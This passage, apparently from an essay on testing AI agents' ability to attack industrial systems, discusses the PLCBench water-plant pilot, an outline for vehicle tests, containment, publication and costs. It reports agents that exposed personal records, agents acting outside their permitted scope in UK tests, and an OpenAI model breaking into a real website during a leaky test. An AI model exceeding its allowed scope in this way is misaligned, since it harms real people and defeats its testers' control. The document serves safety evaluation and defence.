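A benchmark that counted only the flaws each model found would have put Claude Haiku far ahead, even though the plant failed five out of every six checks while the model was working. On the website, the two models that found the most flaws also exposed thousands of personal records.

Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking. Each model had only one run on each target, so the apparent trade-off on the water plant rests on a single run, and a model that did worse on industrial targets may just have been unlucky. Ho used small models because of the cost, and frontier models might be more careful or more disruptive.

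The scoring also needs work. On a separate risk score from 0 to 1, the models with no recorded unsafe changes on the plant scored 0.69, and the one that made such a change scored 0.61. That is a small penalty for endangering a water supply. The availability score combines two outcomes that should be measured separately: a plant that has stopped and a plant that is producing unsafe water.

The pilot's approach of recording side effects is still worth copying. An agent could disrupt a plant by accident when an intruder is only using it to explore, or when the owner uses it to look for flaws. Records of side effects would help testers estimate both risks and determine how much protection they need before letting an agent near real equipment.

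### An outline for vehicles

A vehicle test could follow the same plan, starting with a real car's computers on a bench, connected to a simulated road and a human driver in a simulator. The wheels, brakes and steering would also be simulated at first, so a failed test couldn't hurt anyone.

The markers would record whether the agent obtained valid data from the car, whether a relevant component responded, whether the simulated car failed to do what the driver wanted, and whether the failure continued after the driver reacted. Separate instruments on the bench would measure the response, because the dashboard could be wrong. The test would score loss of control, inconvenience and theft separately.

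Tests on vehicles would need a much shorter time limit than the 30 seconds *PLCBench* used, because a car at 108 km/h covers 900 metres in that time and even a fraction of a second may matter. Singh and colleagues warn that simulations with perfectly regular timing can hide failures that would appear on a real robot, and the same problem could easily affect tests of brakes. Testers would need to show that the test bench responds as quickly as the car does.

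The drivers shouldn't know when a fault will occur, and some journeys should have no faults. The drivers' normal controls and the car's own protections must work. The comparison group could be mechanics and programmers with the same bench, documents and number of days, but no AI. Spare components would matter as much as model fees, because the early university teams ruined many of them.

A separate test should cover the maker's online services, using a private copy of the servers and a fleet of simulated cars. It would measure how many cars an agent could affect before the maker's security team, serving as the active defenders, stopped it. The result would help estimate how many cars an attacker could spread the cost of an attack across.

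Only a few results would justify a test with a complete car. The test should be run on a closed track at low speed, with nobody inside and with an emergency brake that the car's computers can't override. It would check whether the bench results correctly predicted the car's behaviour, not how bad a crash could be.

### Keeping the test itself safe

Agents can accidentally ruin equipment, as one did during Forescout's experiment with a real controller. Testers need spare parts, limits on how quickly an agent can send commands, and physical stops that work without the network. A test water plant can use plain water instead of dangerous chemicals if the test doesn't depend on the chemistry.

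Isolating tests from live networks is just as important. In UK tests in July 2026, some agents acted outside their permitted scope against real people and organisations. Similar incidents can happen when testers give a model internet access by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular accidentally left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one, apparently treating it as part of the test.

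An attack that escapes an industrial test could hit a real facility, such as a pumping station. *PLCBench* used its own controllers on a network with no path to the internet or to any production system. It gave the agents public communication software in advance, so they didn't have to go online for it. Lack of web access may still make a model look weaker than it is, but testers can reduce that bias by supplying offline copies of manuals and tools.

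After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes that allowed most testing to resume: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of its test design. The review includes checking that an agent can solve the task by the intended route, because AISI suspects that models are more likely to break the rules when a task is nearly impossible.

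CISA and the NSA have also issued voluntary guidance on securing such tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the US government's most detailed advice on the subject. A test plant should have a stricter rule that requires a person to watch the process instead of the agent's messages and to be able to cut the power.

### What to publish

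Outsiders can judge a test without having a working attack if they know the test's design, the number of attempts, the success rate at each stage and how the comparison group did. *PLCBench* plans to release its process models, scoring rules and results for each run, but withhold passwords, attack scripts and the exact sequences of commands that succeeded. Readers could then recalculate the reported rates but not replay an attack on the same equipment.

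Outsiders would still have to trust the team about what it withheld. A government laboratory could examine the complete records and publish a short statement on whether they support the results. The manufacturer should also see the records if the test exposes a flaw in its equipment.

Publishing a realistic simulator may be riskier than publishing the results it produces, because attackers often lack a safe place to practise. *PLCBench* plans to release a software version with four simple processes, which seems reasonable because they don't represent any particular plant. But the owners of an accurate copy of a real water works would have good reason to keep it private.

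Keeping some tests private also helps keep scores accurate. Happe and Cito warn that public tests eventually end up in models' training data, so a later model may score too high by repeating memorized answers. They suggest changing names and other details between versions. For a physical process, testers could also change the size of the tanks or the order of the equipment, so that an agent would have to work out how the new plant operates.

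### Cost and the national laboratories

Developers might reasonably object that such tests cost too much, or that building a place to practise industrial attacks is dangerous. A developer with no industrial staff would probably run a test plant badly, and a private company might be tempted to cut the operators and the comparison group first because they are the slowest and most expensive parts.

National laboratories already have much of what the tests need, such as PNNL's model water treatment plant. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also in the United States, has assembled a cyber range for evaluating AI security tools at scale, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Laboratories like these are used to handling information they can't publish, and their engineers understand industrial processes. Using their plants would also avoid creating new hazardous sites.

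Testers who own a plant may still not have much time to spare on it. If each participant needed the plant for a day, a trial with 16 people in each of two groups would take more than six working weeks, and one with 160 in each group would take over a year. Most participants would therefore have to use hardware-in-the-loop copies, with only a sample of the results repeated on the plant. This would also reduce the danger, since few agents would control a real pump.

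The laboratories would need access to new models before release, which even AISI doesn't always get. They would also need permission to publish at least the success rates, so that a town could use them to decide whether its waterworks needs a separate safety system. A secret result could still help a government decide whether to restrict a model.
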